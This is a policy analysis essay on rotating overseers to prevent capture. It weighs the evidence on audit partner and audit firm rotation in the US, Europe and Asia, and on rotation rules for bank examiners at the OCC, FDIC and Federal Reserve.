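Lead partners worked fewer hours in their fourth and fifth years, with the sharpest drop in the fifth. That resembles the slackening before a compulsory change that Winn found in the laboratory, but some of it may be due to shadowing, with the successor taking over part of the work.

In CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), Gipper suggests that preparations such as shadowing probably explain why evidence of a fresh look was so hard to find. This is plausible, because a successor who has spent a year beside the outgoing partner knows where to look but has also heard the reasons for every earlier judgment, and perhaps agreed with them. Shadowing would then reduce both newcomers' mistakes and their independence. The study can't show how large each effect was, because it has no group of large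 clients whose partners changed without preparation.

Changing more people at once had a larger effect. When the lead and reviewing partners both started at a client in the same year, the client's likelihood of announcing a restatement rose more than it usually does after a change of lead partner alone. The new team, in which neither partner had approved the earlier work, was also more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls.

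That could reflect a fresh look, but Gipper and colleagues also describe these changes as more disruptive. The draft adds that a firm may replace both partners because the client is already performing badly or reporting aggressively, in which case more problems would come to light whoever the new partners were. The result is therefore a weak argument for rotating whole teams.

US rules make joint changes less common. When the SEC introduced the five-year limit, it gave reviewing partners an extra year before the limit applied, so that firms could stagger the two departures. With staggering, one of the two most senior people always remembers last year's audit, but also has earlier judgments to defend.

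### Why other studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a benefit. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) studied companies that had named their audit partners in letters to the SEC, and found a rise in restatement announcements after rotation, a sign that new partners took a fresh look. Gipper and colleagues found the same rise in a much larger sample, but not the improvement in other measures that they expected from a real benefit. Exposing old errors seems worthwhile in itself, since investors would otherwise keep relying on wrong figures. There is much less evidence that rotation improves the accounts that follow.

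Kuang, Li, Sherwood and Whited studied only partner changes that the five-year limit forced. They searched 1.3 million company filings for the rare cases in which a company gave the limit as the reason for a new partner, and added others from letters to the SEC, for a total of 171 changes between 2003 and 2019. CPA Practice Advisor reports that they compared the one or two years before each change with the same period after it. They found no decline in audit quality before the change and no material improvement afterwards. They found some evidence that material misstatements became more likely under the new partner, but urged caution because the sample was small and misstatements are rare. Companies that volunteer this information may also be unusual.

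Other studies had to guess when partners changed. Litt and colleagues (2014) studied companies that had recently switched audit firms and assumed the first partner stayed for exactly five years. They found lower quality after the assumed change. But 38% of the partner changes in Gipper's data came before the five-year limit, so many of the assumed dates were probably wrong.

Early changes also distort results when researchers mix them with compulsory ones. In *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz link early changes to restatements and adverse PCAOB inspections, except where an ordinary event such as a retirement or promotion explains the change. A firm that has just discovered a bad audit may well replace the partner. If researchers count that as compulsory rotation, they compare an unusually bad year under the old partner with a normal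 year under the new one, and wrongly attribute the difference to rotation.

One fear is that clients will use rotation to get rid of strict auditors. This can happen, and Gipper cites Arthur Andersen's removal of its partner Carl Bass from the Enron audit. But if this were the main reason for these early changes, audits should look unusually good just before the partner leaves. On average they looked worse, which suggests that audit firms removed at least some partners for poor work.

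Results from other countries vary even more. Gipper's survey of earlier research includes Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), who used audit adjustments in China, among the studies that found compulsory rotation improved quality. Chi and colleagues (2009) found no change in Taiwan. In Australia, Carey and Simnett (2006) found that quality fell the longer partners stayed with a client. Chi and Huang (2005), also studying Taiwan, found that quality rose and then fell over a partner's tenure, as we would expect if partners spend the early years learning about a client and later become too comfortable.

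Length of tenure may explain part of this. Many of the foreign studies used data from before five-year limits became common, so they could include partners who had stayed much longer than US law now allows. If harm from familiarity builds slowly, it is most likely to show up in those studies.

The risk of being caught also differs between countries. US auditors face PCAOB inspections, costly lawsuits and close attention from investors, which give partners reasons to stay strict with clients they like. Many foreign samples exist only because the law requires auditors to be publicly named, which may itself change how partners behave by giving them a personal reputation to protect.

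Fitzgerald, Omer and Thompson (2015) studied how often auditors reported weak financial controls at US charities and other not-for-profit bodies that receive federal money. No law requires partner rotation in these audits, although audit firms generally have internal policies that move the partner after seven years. The results were consistent with partners being captured as they stayed on.

### Does the cap work, or is it unnecessary?

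Gipper and colleagues could compare only the first five years of a partner's tenure with one another, because the law does not allow a sixth. Their flat result could mean that familiarity does little harm to US audits however long it lasts, so the cap imposes a burden without any benefit. It could equally mean that the harm takes more than five years to appear and the cap removes partners before then. They acknowledge that the study can't show whether five years is the best limit or whether a longer one would give similar results.

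A flat result could also occur because a partner's growing knowledge of the client offsets growing leniency. The best policy would then preserve that knowledge and limit the leniency in some other way.

Rotation might even improve every audit without the improvement showing up in these comparisons. A partner who knows that a successor will soon read the files has a reason to be careful from the first year. Quality would then be higher in all five years than without the rule, but the first year would look just like the fifth. This would also explain why the successor's fresh look has a weak effect, since a careful predecessor leaves little to find. To test this, researchers would need to compare similar audits with and without a cap, or under caps of different lengths.

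Averages can also hide the few cases that a rotation rule is mainly meant to prevent. Companies in the study later restated their accounts for 17% of the years it covered. If one partner in fifty was captured, and this doubled the rate at their clients to 34%, the overall rate would rise only to about 17.3%. Such a small change would be very hard to notice, though those few audits could include a failure on the scale of Enron.

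This leaves little support for a cap shorter than five years for US audit partners. A shorter cap would mean more audits in a partner's first year, when hours are higher and fees are lower, and the best data don't show the decline it would be meant to prevent. The case for a longer cap is also unproven, because nobody has comparable data on US partners at large firms in their sixth or seventh year. The Australian and not-for-profit results give some reason to worry about those years, although both come from settings with different rules.

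The five-year limit for US audit partners may not suit other kinds of overseer. Audit partners work under a reviewing partner, outside inspectors and the threat of lawsuits, and any of these may have kept quality steady. An inspector who works alone and whose decisions nobody rechecks could become lenient much sooner.

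## Replacing the whole organisation: audit firms

Rotating partners leaves the audit firm and its fee in place, so some legislators have required companies to replace the firm as well. A firm that has to leave anyway loses less by standing up to a client. It also knows that a competitor with no reason to hide its mistakes will soon examine the accounts it approved. However, the departing firm may still want to please the client in the hope of selling it tax advice or consulting afterwards.

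The European Commission also wanted more competition. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*, de Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld (2020) describe its concern that four accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, dominate the audits of large companies. The Commission hoped that compulsory rotation would help smaller firms win some of this work.

### Where legislators have tried it

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firm since 1975. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) describes how the rule developed. At first a company appointed a firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, so the firm had to leave after nine years. In 2006, after the scandals at Enron and the Italian food company Parmalat, Italy also began requiring audit partners to rotate after six years,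 and replaced the three short appointments with a single nine-year one.

Horton and colleagues date Spain's rotation rule from 1989 to 1995, but Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, writes that Spain repealed it before it took effect. These accounts can both be right if Spain passed a limit on tenure and repealed it before any audit firm had reached it. Spanish auditors would then have spent several years expecting mandatory rotation.

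South Korea required firm rotation from 2006 to 2010. Austria and the Czech Republic also adopted it and soon gave it up.

The European Union passed its rule in 2014 and began to apply it in June 2016. An audit firm may audit a listed company, bank or insurer for up to ten years and must then wait four years before auditing it again. Member states can set a shorter limit, or allow up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender and up to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. In exceptional cases the national regulator can add two more years. Partners must still rotate after seven years at most.

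The tender option weakens the rule a good deal because the existing firm can bid for the work and win. In countries that allow this extension, a company may keep the same auditor for 20 years, about twice as long as in the Netherlands, which does not allow it. The original proposal was a six-year limit.

The EU phased the rule in, starting with companies that had the longest-serving auditors. From June 2020, a company could not reappoint an audit firm that had already served it for 20 years by June 2014. For firms that had served between 11 and 19 years, the date was June 2023. These transition periods have now expired, so the rule applies in full, including in Spain, Austria and the Czech Republic, which had abandoned their own versions. The United Kingdom kept its audit rules in line with the EU's after leaving.

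In the United States, the PCAOB raised the idea of compulsory firm rotation in 2011. The House of Representatives voted against it in July 2013, and the PCAOB dropped the idea in early 2014, which Horton and colleagues attribute to political pressure. US law still limits only how long audit partners can stay with a client.

### What happened to the audits

Under Italy's old system, an audit firm could be renewed after each of its first two terms but not after its third. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) found that auditors insisted on more cautious accounts in the third term than in the six years before it. We would expect this if firms are lenient with clients while they hope to be renewed. But a firm also knows its client better by its seventh year, and Horton and colleagues point out that the study can't separate these explanations.

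Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015) found that auditors were less conservative in their first three years with a client than in the next six, although a new audit firm put in more hours. On these results, a company gets stricter audits before each change and weaker ones after it. Corbella and colleagues (2015) found no effect on audit quality when Italian companies moved between the four largest firms, but an improvement when they moved between smaller ones.

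The Spanish evidence concerns only the expectation of rotation. Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009) studied how often auditors warned that a company might not survive, a warning clients dislike. Auditors who expected a compulsory change were no more likely to give this warning. This counts against the claim that an audit firm becomes more willing to displease a client once it knows it will lose that client, although the Spanish limit may have been too far off to influence auditors.

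Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) studied audit hours, fees and quality in South Korea and found that compulsory rotation did not change quality. Kim and colleagues (2015), however, found better audits and more warnings that companies might not survive after compulsory changes of firm than after voluntary ones. Companies often change auditor voluntarily because they have fallen out with the old one or want a more lenient opinion, so audits may be better after a compulsory change than after a voluntary one even if rotation improves nothing.

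In 2012 the Dutch parliament passed an eight-year limit, due to apply from 2014, then postponed it and finally dropped it in favour of the EU rule. By then many companies had already changed firm to prepare for it, which accidentally created an unusual test. De Jong and colleagues studied the annual reports of 114 Dutch listed companies for 2012 to 2016, and 74 of them had changed firm at least once.

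They checked seven possible signs of a strict or independent auditor, such as a qualified opinion, a late annual report or a profit warning. They compared ordinary years with the old firm's last year, the new firm's first year and the year in which the company decided to change. The only clear relationship was that the odds of a profit warning or a write-down were about two-thirds lower in the old firm's last year, which could mean that departing auditors had stopped challenging their clients. But they made 21 comparisons (seven signs in three kinds of year), and we would expect about one to pass the usual statistical test by chance.

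### Is it the firm or the partner?

Italy and the EU require rotation of audit partners as well as firms, so researchers can compare the two kinds of change under the same law. Two studies have done so, with opposite results.

Federsel used key audit matters, the issues an auditor names in its published report as the most significant in that year's audit. If a new auditor takes a fresh look, some of these issues should change. The sample covered 6,103 annual audits of 1,542 companies in 29 European countries from 2018 to 2022, excluding banks and insurers. The companies changed audit firm 555 times and changed partner within the same firm 1,089 times.

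When neither the partner nor the firm changed, 19% of the matters in an average report were new that year, compared with 22% under a new partner and 37% under a new firm. The total number of matters barely rose, so new firms mostly replaced one concern with another. The results for compulsory changes of firm were similar, although only 101 of the 555 changes were compulsory.

Horton and colleagues studied 227 non-financial companies on the Milan stock exchange from 2006 to 2012. These companies had 76 compulsory changes of audit firm and 74 of partner within a firm. The researchers treated smaller gaps between actual and predicted working capital, accruals and revenue as a sign of a better audit.

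Under a new partner, the gaps shrank by 26% to 36% of their average size. Changing the firm as well brought no further improvement. Share prices also followed reported profits more closely in years with a new partner, as if investors trusted the figures more. This last result disappeared when the researchers compared only the year of the change with the year before.

The two studies report a change of firm differently, which makes their tables easy to misread. Federsel compares it with no change at all. Horton and colleagues count every change of firm as a change of partner too, so their figure for the firm shows only what a new firm adds. Summing their two figures puts both studies on the same footing:

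| Compared with no change | Share of key audit matters that are new (Federsel) | Unexplained working capital, % of assets (Horton and colleagues) | Unexplained accruals, % of assets | Unexplained revenue, % of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partner, same firm | +2.9 points | −3.6 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| New firm and new partner | +18.2 points | +1.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The conflict remains after this adjustment, so it isn't explained by how the studies count auditor changes. In Italy, though, the difference between changing firms and changing partners is statistically significant only for working capital. For accruals and revenue, a new firm may have been as good as a new partner.

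A better explanation is that the studies measure different things. Suppose an auditor has listed brands, sales and stock as a company's key audit matters, and a new firm replaces stock with pensions. Federsel's measure counts this as a fresh look, since a third of the list is new. But if the stock and pension figures were correct all along, the accounts don't change and the Italian measures show no effect.

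If a new partner keeps all three matters but rejects an optimistic value for the stock, the Italian measures would show a better audit and Federsel's would show no change. Both studies could therefore be right about the same companies.

Key audit matters can also change for reasons that have little to do with the client. De Jong and colleagues found that in at least 17 of the Dutch first-year audits (23%), the new firm listed the first-year audit itself as a key audit matter. Unless researchers remove such entries, they count as new. If firms across Europe did the same, these entries alone could account for almost half of the extra new matters after a change of firm. They can't explain why new firms also dropped more of the old matters, 1.12 per report compared with 0.61 when nobody changed.

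Rousseau and Zehms (2024) found that in the UK, the matters an auditor reports for a new client resemble those the same auditor reports for existing clients. The resemblance was stronger between clients that shared a partner than between clients that shared a firm. Some of what is new in the reports after a change of auditor may therefore come from the new auditor's habits and not from anything they noticed at the client.

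Some evidence links new key audit matters to better audits. In Taiwan, Lin and Yen (2022) found no general improvement in accruals after compulsory partner changes, but did find one where the key audit matters also changed. The obvious next step would be to measure both accruals and key audit matters across the same changes of audit firm.

The Italian result has its own weaknesses. Of the 74 changes of partner within a firm, 38 were in 2006, when the new law removed every partner who had served six years or more. The gain may therefore come largely from ending unusually long relationships, and a rule that moves every partner at year six might achieve less. The improvement in working capital also fell from 3.6% of assets to 1.6% when Horton and colleagues left out companies that had made any voluntary change.

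Horton and colleagues raise another possibility, that partner rotation may work in Italy because firms must rotate too. An Italian partner and the colleague who succeeds them both know that a rival firm will take over within nine years, so neither can count on errors staying inside the firm. If that is why Italian partners improved, abolishing firm rotation would also remove the benefit of partner rotation. US audits gained little from new partners, which fits this idea because US firms can stay indefinitely. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and nobody can test the idea in Italy because it has never had partner rotation alone. From 1993 to 2004, when Italy rotated only firms, a new firm made no clear difference to audit quality.

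A legislator who already requires partner rotation therefore has reasonable evidence that a new firm would focus on different areas, but little evidence that the accounts would be more accurate. The case for firm rotation is stronger where a whole firm may have grown dependent on a client, because partner rotation can't address that. The studies measure average audits, so they provide little evidence about such cases.

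### The first year under a new firm

A new firm has to learn the client's business, systems and history from scratch, and it often starts late. In Federsel's data, 68% of changes took place in the second quarter of the year the new firm was to audit.

De Jong and colleagues say their study shows that errors are more likely in first-year audits, but they relied on survey answers and did not count actual errors. In 2017 they surveyed auditors, companies, regulators and users of accounts, including investors, and 278 people answered at least one question. Of the roughly 170 who answered the questions on first-year audits, 57% agreed that the risk of deficiencies was higher in that year and 18% disagreed. The largest group in the survey was auditors licensed to audit listed companies, banks and insurers, who have an interest in keeping their clients.

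About two-thirds of the survey's respondents still wanted a limit on how long a firm can serve, and 70% thought the EU rules reduced the danger of familiarity, but only 39% thought the rules improved audit quality. A 2022 study for the European Commission found that members of company audit committees saw some benefit in rotating both firms and partners. Committee members can judge how willing an auditor is to challenge managers, but they can't easily tell what the auditor missed.

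Fee discounts make the first year riskier. A new audit firm has more work to do, yet in the Netherlands the typical fee fell by 4% in the first year, when it would normally have risen slightly. Fees fell by 9.4% on average for companies in the AEX, the index of the 25 largest companies on the Amsterdam exchange, while other companies paid 16.3% more. De Jong and colleagues call this the "trophy client effect", because audit firms seem willing to charge less for a prestigious client. One respondent claimed that new audits often sold at 50% below cost. At least one company used the change of auditor to cut its audit back to the legal minimum.

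A firm that has underpriced a first-year audit has a reason to spend fewer hours on it, even though a first-year audit needs more. Regulators can respond by inspecting first-year audits more often, especially those with a large discount, as de Jong and colleagues suggest. This would have fewer drawbacks than abandoning rotation, and the inspections would provide the evidence on actual errors that the survey could not.

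Over the longer term, costs seem to have risen only a little. *EU Statutory Audit Reform* (Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac, 2019), a study for the European Parliament, found a modest rise in average audit costs after the reform, which it attributed to longer hours and the greater difficulty of auditing multinational groups. The audit firms themselves supplied the figures on hours. The reform also introduced key audit matters and restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, so rotation probably accounts for only part of the rise.

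### A market with four large suppliers

Rotation can only work if another firm can take the client. According to *Competition in the Audit Market*, the four largest firms in the United States did 67% of public company audits in 2010 but collected more than 94% of the fees. The gap shows that smaller firms mostly audit smaller companies. In 2011 the same four firms had over 85% of the market in most EU countries.

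The EU hoped that rotation would loosen the largest audit firms' hold on the market, but the effect so far has been small. Willekens and colleagues compared data from before and after the reform, covering 2013 to 2017, and found that market concentration across the EU stayed about the same, though it fell in almost half of the member states and in the market for auditing financial companies.

In countries that applied rotation strictly, both the combined share of the four largest firms and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) fell. The HHI is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. If four firms have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If they move to 25% each, it falls to 2,500, even though no new firm has entered. The large firms' shares did become more equal in the strict countries, which probably explains some of the fall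 in the index there.

In a before-and-after comparison, a general trend can also look like an effect of the law. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, a paper presented in 2026, addresses this by comparing the affected companies with three groups that the new rule did not affect in the same way: European companies without publicly held shares, companies in the United States, and companies in Italy, which already had rotation. If concentration fell by the same amount in these groups, the rule did not cause the fall. The estimated reduction was "limited or absent".

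The individual changes suggest why. Of the 555 changes of firm in Federsel's sample, 398 were from one of the four largest firms to another. Another 77 companies left the four for a smaller firm, but 37 moved the other way, so smaller firms gained only 40 clients overall. Bidding for a large company's audit is expensive, and a small firm may not have offices wherever the client has subsidiaries. Grant Thornton announced in 2018 that it would no longer compete to audit the largest UK companies, and de Jong and colleagues report that several firms had also left the market for auditing listed Dutch companies by 2020.

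Rotation also does not guarantee that the remaining firms will compete. In 2000, 25 years after Italy began to require rotation, an investigation found that large Italian audit firms had colluded over fees.

For a large multinational company, then, a compulsory change usually means choosing among three firms. If one of them already sells the company consulting that an auditor may not provide, only two remain. The EU's four-year cooling-off period also lets two firms alternate as a client's auditor indefinitely, since the first can return as soon as the second has served its ten years. A cooling-off period of more than ten years would prevent this, but it would leave the company with one fewer firm to choose from.

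## Choosing which posts to rotate: bank examiners and other resident inspectors

A company can hire a new audit firm, but a bank does not get a new regulator every ten years. The regulator can only rotate its own staff, so it must decide which of them to move. The examiners who work inside the bank are the obvious candidates, but managers at the regulator's office can change what those examiners write.

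### How regulators supervise a large bank

Each US bank answers mainly to one of three federal regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC supervises most of those that haven't. All three examine small banks in separate visits, usually 12 to 18 months apart, but they supervise large banks continuously.

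In March 2018 the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, according to GAO, or an average of 36 per bank. Each bank's team is divided into groups that cover one kind of risk, such as lending or capital markets, under a team lead. An examiner-in-charge runs the whole team. Four deputy comptrollers, each responsible for several large banks, oversee the examiners-in-charge.

Some of these teams work in OCC offices and others on the bank's premises. In 2013 a panel of outside reviewers recommended moving teams into shared OCC offices where practicable. It also warned that examiners could "get stale" and become too familiar with a bank's middle managers. The OCC started to act on this. American Banker reported that the new Comptroller, Joseph Otting, cancelled the plan in 2017 as impractical. He argued that the OCC had other ways to keep examiners independent, including rotating them.

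When examiners find a problem, the regulator can respond with increasing force. The FDIC's mildest written response is a supervisory recommendation, which the bank should deal with in the normal course of business. A more serious problem becomes a "matter requiring board attention", which the bank's directors must address. The next steps are informal enforcement actions, such as a written commitment to fix the problem, and then formal ones, such as fines or orders to stop a practice. Regulators also rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, and a rating of 3 or worse typically leads to enforcement.

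Examiners propose these steps, but managers often make the final decision. At the FDIC, an examiner who thinks a lingering problem doesn't need enforcement must justify this in writing to regional managers, who decide. A captured manager could therefore protect a bank even if its examiners are independent, for example by changing a proposed rating from 3 to 2.

### Who has to move

GAO has described the three regulators' rules in a series of reviews:

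| Regulator | Post | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Central point of contact for a large or foreign bank | Generally 5 years |
| OCC | Examiner-in-charge of a large bank | 5 years |
| OCC | Team lead at a large bank | 10 years in one position |
| OCC | Deputy comptroller | No limit |
| OCC | Large-bank examiner below team lead | No limit |
| FDIC | Examiner-in-charge of a large bank | 5 years, then at least 24 months away |
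| FDIC | Examiner-in-charge of a small bank | 2 examinations in a row |
| FDIC | Case manager | No limit |

The OCC's ten-year limit does not stop a team lead from spending 20 years at one bank. OCC officials told GAO that she could oversee credit risk for ten years and then asset management for another ten, because the change of subject counted as a rotation. She would still deal with different managers in the new post and could take a fresh look at their work.

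The OCC also used compliance with its rotation rule to judge its risk of capture, and this team lead would count as fully compliant in her twentieth year. A rule meant to limit examiners' familiarity with a bank should count a move as rotation only if the examiner leaves that bank.

In August 2018 the OCC's rule covered 23.2% of the staff in its large-bank office, namely the managers who made day-to-day supervisory decisions. A union agreement covered the other employees, and the OCC had not extended the rule to them, though officials said they were interested in doing so.

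Exempting ordinary examiners from rotation is easier to defend than this history suggests. They see a lot of the bank's staff but have little power to favour the bank, so they meet only half of the test that the SEC applied to audit partners. They also provide continuity when a new examiner-in-charge arrives, because they remember the bank's past. The exemption for deputy comptrollers is harder to justify, since they have authority over several of the country's largest banks. It had probably done little harm by 2019, when the deputies then in office had served about three and a half years on average.

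Small banks can get a different examiner without anyone changing posts. If a bank has less than $10 billion in assets and generally satisfactory ratings, a state banking agency may carry out every other examination. GAO lists this alternation among the FDIC's safeguards against capture. It resembles the pattern that worked best at medical-device plants, where a colleague inspected the plant between one investigator's visits. Regulators that combine alternation with a limit on consecutive examinations need to specify whether a state examination resets the count.

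### The post the FDIC left out

An FDIC case manager looks after a set group of banks from a regional office. The examiner-in-charge drafts the report on a bank, and the case manager reviews it. A case manager who disagrees with a proposed rating can change it after discussing it with the examiner-in-charge, if regional managers approve. The case manager also writes the letter that accompanies the report and tracks whether the bank fixes its problems. At a large bank, the case manager coordinates all the FDIC's communications with the bank.

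Despite this influence, case managers don't have to rotate. FDIC policy requires rotation only for people whose work mostly involves continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining a bank, and who deal routinely with its staff and are present on site. Case managers visit their banks only for occasional meetings, so the FDIC concluded that the policy didn't apply to them.

Presence on site is a poor test of which overseers should rotate. It is only a partial measure of how well an overseer knows the bank's managers, because people can also build a relationship through years of calls and letters. It doesn't measure the overseer's power at all. A junior examiner who spends every day at the bank can do less for it than a case manager who visits twice a year and can change its rating.

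The FDIC and the OCC seem to have treated rotating supervisors and keeping them outside banks as substitutes. The OCC defended keeping teams inside banks partly by arguing that the teams rotated, while the FDIC defended leaving case managers in the same posts partly by arguing that they worked outside the banks.

The rules on later employment have a similar gap. A senior FDIC examiner may not work for a bank they examined until a year after leaving the agency. The definition of a senior examiner requires continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining the bank. FDIC officials told GAO in 2020 that generally only the examiners-in-charge of large banks met it. On that reading, the ban would not stop a case manager from going straight to a bank they had overseen.

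Rotating only the examiner-in-charge may give a bank more reason to cultivate the case manager, who stays while the bank has to get to know a new examiner-in-charge every five years.

### What GAO found in 2024

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost of $3.2 billion to the fund that insures deposits. The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and the FDIC supervised Signature. Both regulators had identified problems at these banks as early as 2018, but neither had taken enforcement action. GAO then reviewed documents from 60 banks and interviewed 109 examiners to examine how all three federal bank regulators decide when to take stronger action.

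The most worrying accounts came from the FDIC. GAO spoke to examiners from four of its banks, and those from two described managers substantially changing or deleting their findings without asking them. One examiner-in-charge discovered that findings were missing only on seeing the final report as it went to the bank. Examiners also described biased behaviour by case managers at two banks, including possibly inappropriate informal meetings with the banks.

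One team said that management had added a violation to its report without explanation or supporting evidence, so not every change favoured the bank. A captured manager would mostly soften findings, whereas a careless or overbearing one might change them in either direction. GAO's examples include changes in both directions but don't show how common each was. Some of what the examiners described may therefore have been bad management, which rotation would only move to another bank.

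The FDIC objected that some findings seemed to rest only on interviews with individual examiners. GAO had promised the examiners anonymity because some feared retaliation, so it did not give FDIC management the details of what they said. Examiners probably wouldn't have spoken openly without that promise, but it meant the FDIC couldn't check particular accusations or put them in context.

The sample also can't show how common these problems are. GAO deliberately chose banks with many supervisory concerns, and the examiners it interviewed included some who oversaw banks that had failed or were slow to fix problems. Such banks are good places to look for weaknesses in supervision, but those weaknesses are probably more common there than at the average bank.

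### The FDIC's reply

The FDIC rejected rotation for case managers, arguing that they were themselves a defence against capture. This argument has some merit, because if an examiner-in-charge grows fond of a bank, their report is still reviewed by a case manager who hasn't been working alongside the bank's staff. GAO had also treated case managers' reviews as a safeguard in its 2020 review.

But this defence depends on the case manager staying independent and checking the work properly. In the same review, GAO looked at eight examinations of small banks. Two of the reports left out some of the high-risk areas in the plan, yet the paperwork for both stated that the examiners had followed the plan. This suggests that the second check was less reliable than the FDIC implied, though it isn't evidence of capture.

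The FDIC also complained that the other two regulators had no post equivalent to its case managers, so it was unclear whom GAO had compared them with. The FDIC had the better argument here. GAO had compared them with the Federal Reserve's central points of contact and the OCC's examiners-in-charge, but the FDIC already rotated its own examiners-in-charge after the same five years. The OCC's deputy comptrollers, who are above its examiners-in-charge as the FDIC's case managers are in practice, did not have to rotate either, so the OCC may have had a similar gap.

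The argument for rotating case managers doesn't depend on that comparison, because they influence how the FDIC treats a bank, deal with the bank regularly and can stay assigned to it for as long as the FDIC allows. GAO kept its recommendation but limited it to the largest and most complex banks, and asked the FDIC only to consider a rotation requirement. It accepted that a rule for every case manager could be onerous, since most of the banks the FDIC supervises are small and simple.

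GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations*, a letter to the FDIC's chairman dated 8 June 2026, again called for rotation. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* says the 2024 review gave evidence of capture, but GAO had claimed only that there was a risk of it.

By the time of the letter, the FDIC had adopted another of the 2024 recommendations. Managers must now consult the examination team and other relevant staff before making substantive changes to findings at large banks. The OCC and the Federal Reserve already held meetings for this purpose.

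Consultation may do more than rotation to stop managers from overriding examiners. It exposes a disputed change before the report goes out, whereas a five-year limit could leave a biased manager in place for years. Consultation is less useful against a manager who sincerely shares the bank's view and can persuade colleagues. Rotation would eventually replace that manager with someone who might see the bank differently, which is a reason to have both.

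Rotating case managers should also cost less than rotating resident examiners, because two case managers in the same regional office could swap banks without moving house. In March 2024 the FDIC continuously examined 55 banks and had six regional offices, an average of about nine banks per region.

Finding enough experienced examiners may be harder. American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* reports that the FDIC lost 20% of its staff in 2025 and its office for supervising complex banks lost roughly the same share. A smaller staff has fewer people who can take over a difficult bank, and a rotation that goes badly would hurt it more.

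### Policy reviews are not measurements of rotation

These reviews describe the regulators' rules, how well staff followed them and where a captured official could do harm. They do not compare banks whose supervisors rotated with similar banks whose supervisors stayed, so they cannot show whether rotation leads to tougher ratings, earlier enforcement or fewer failures.

The bank failures of 2023 are weak evidence for rotation too. Silicon Valley Bank was supervised by the Federal Reserve, which generally rotates the lead supervisors of its large banks. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank collapsed eight months later. GAO suggested that the lack of enforceable standards on governance and risk management may have delayed stronger action, and a new supervisor would have faced the same obstacle.

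GAO estimated that the OCC and the Federal Reserve each closed 72% of their supervisory concerns within two years, while the FDIC closed 80% at its continuously examined banks. The FDIC was the only one of the three that did not rotate its case managers, so its higher rate might seem to count against rotation.

But a concern can close quickly either because the bank fixed the problem or because its supervisor was too easily satisfied. The figures also cover different mixes of problems, since the FDIC's include minor recommendations, whereas the Federal Reserve may not put minor concerns in writing.

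A better study would follow the same bank before and after a compulsory change of supervisor. If familiarity had made the old supervisor lenient, the new one should find problems that existed before the change and lower the bank's ratings, even without a sudden decline in its condition. Researchers would also need to check the bank's later losses, since a newcomer may be stricter without being more accurate.

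Such a study requires records of what the previous team decided to leave out. In 2019 GAO found that the OCC required its large-bank teams to delete drafts of key documents and did not require them to record the discussions behind important decisions. A successor could read the final letter to the bank but might never learn that an examiner had proposed a harsher one. By 2024 the OCC required large-bank examiners to record why they had left a proposed concern or possible violation out of the final letter. These records make a fresh look much easier because a newcomer can see which judgments to question.

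### The supervisor at Southwest Airlines

In the Southwest case, the inspectors were warning of problems and their supervisor was holding them back. Rotating only the inspectors would have left the supervisor in place, so the Inspector General's recommendation to rotate supervisory inspectors targeted the right post.

The FAA rejected the recommendation, but by its own estimates, rotating only principal inspectors would have cost less than a tenth as much as rotating every flight inspector. An agency that can't afford to rotate everyone can start with the people who can stop a finding from going further. In aviation that may be a local supervisor, and in banking it may be someone who rarely visits the bank.

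### When the whole office defers to the banks

Choosing the right posts helps less if everyone in the office shares the same attitude. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a study of the lessons of the financial crisis, focusing on how it supervised banks. David Beim, the Columbia Business School professor who wrote the study, later told a Senate subcommittee that the New York Fed suffered from weak regulatory capture. According to GAO's summary of his testimony, the New York Fed did not strictly enforce its requirements because it deferred to the firms it supervised.

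American Banker reports that a former New York Fed employee sued in 2013, alleging that the Fed had fired her for refusing to change findings critical of Goldman Sachs. A court dismissed the suit, and her allegation remains unproven. If it is true, the pressure to be lenient came from her own employer, so a new examiner at Goldman Sachs would have faced it too, knowing that she had been fired for resisting it.

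Rotating examiners within the New York Fed would have weakened their ties to particular firms but left much of this culture of deference intact. In 2017 the New York Fed supervised nine of the 13 firms in the Federal Reserve's programme for the largest financial institutions, including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, so an examiner could move from one of these firms to another and still work for the same institution, with the same ideas about how to treat a bank.

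Moving examiners between the regional Reserve Banks would bring in more outsiders, but it is a bigger step because each Reserve Bank is a separate corporation in a different city. In 2017 the Reserve Banks in Richmond and San Francisco each supervised only one firm in the programme, so their examiners could rotate to another such firm only by moving to a different Reserve Bank. Even after such a move, a lone newcomer in a large office may be more likely to adopt its habits than to change them.

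The Federal Reserve changed who took part in decisions when it created its programme for the largest firms in 2010, with staff from the Board of Governors in Washington and several Reserve Banks. Each firm has its own team, but other teams examine a single issue at several firms, and committees drawn from across the system oversee the work. The New York Fed also reorganised its supervision group after Beim's report, a change its president said was meant to promote unbiased analysis.

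Outside review is better suited than rotation to dealing with a shared culture. If one office has come to accept a risky practice, people from elsewhere can compare its judgments with how other offices treat similar firms, while the local examiners stay in place and keep their knowledge of the bank. In its 2017 review, GAO concluded that Board oversight made decisions more accountable, but that weak guidance and monitoring meant the four Reserve Banks might not be applying the safeguards consistently. GAO did not test whether any of them was captured, so its review can't establish whether the reforms ended the deference Beim described.

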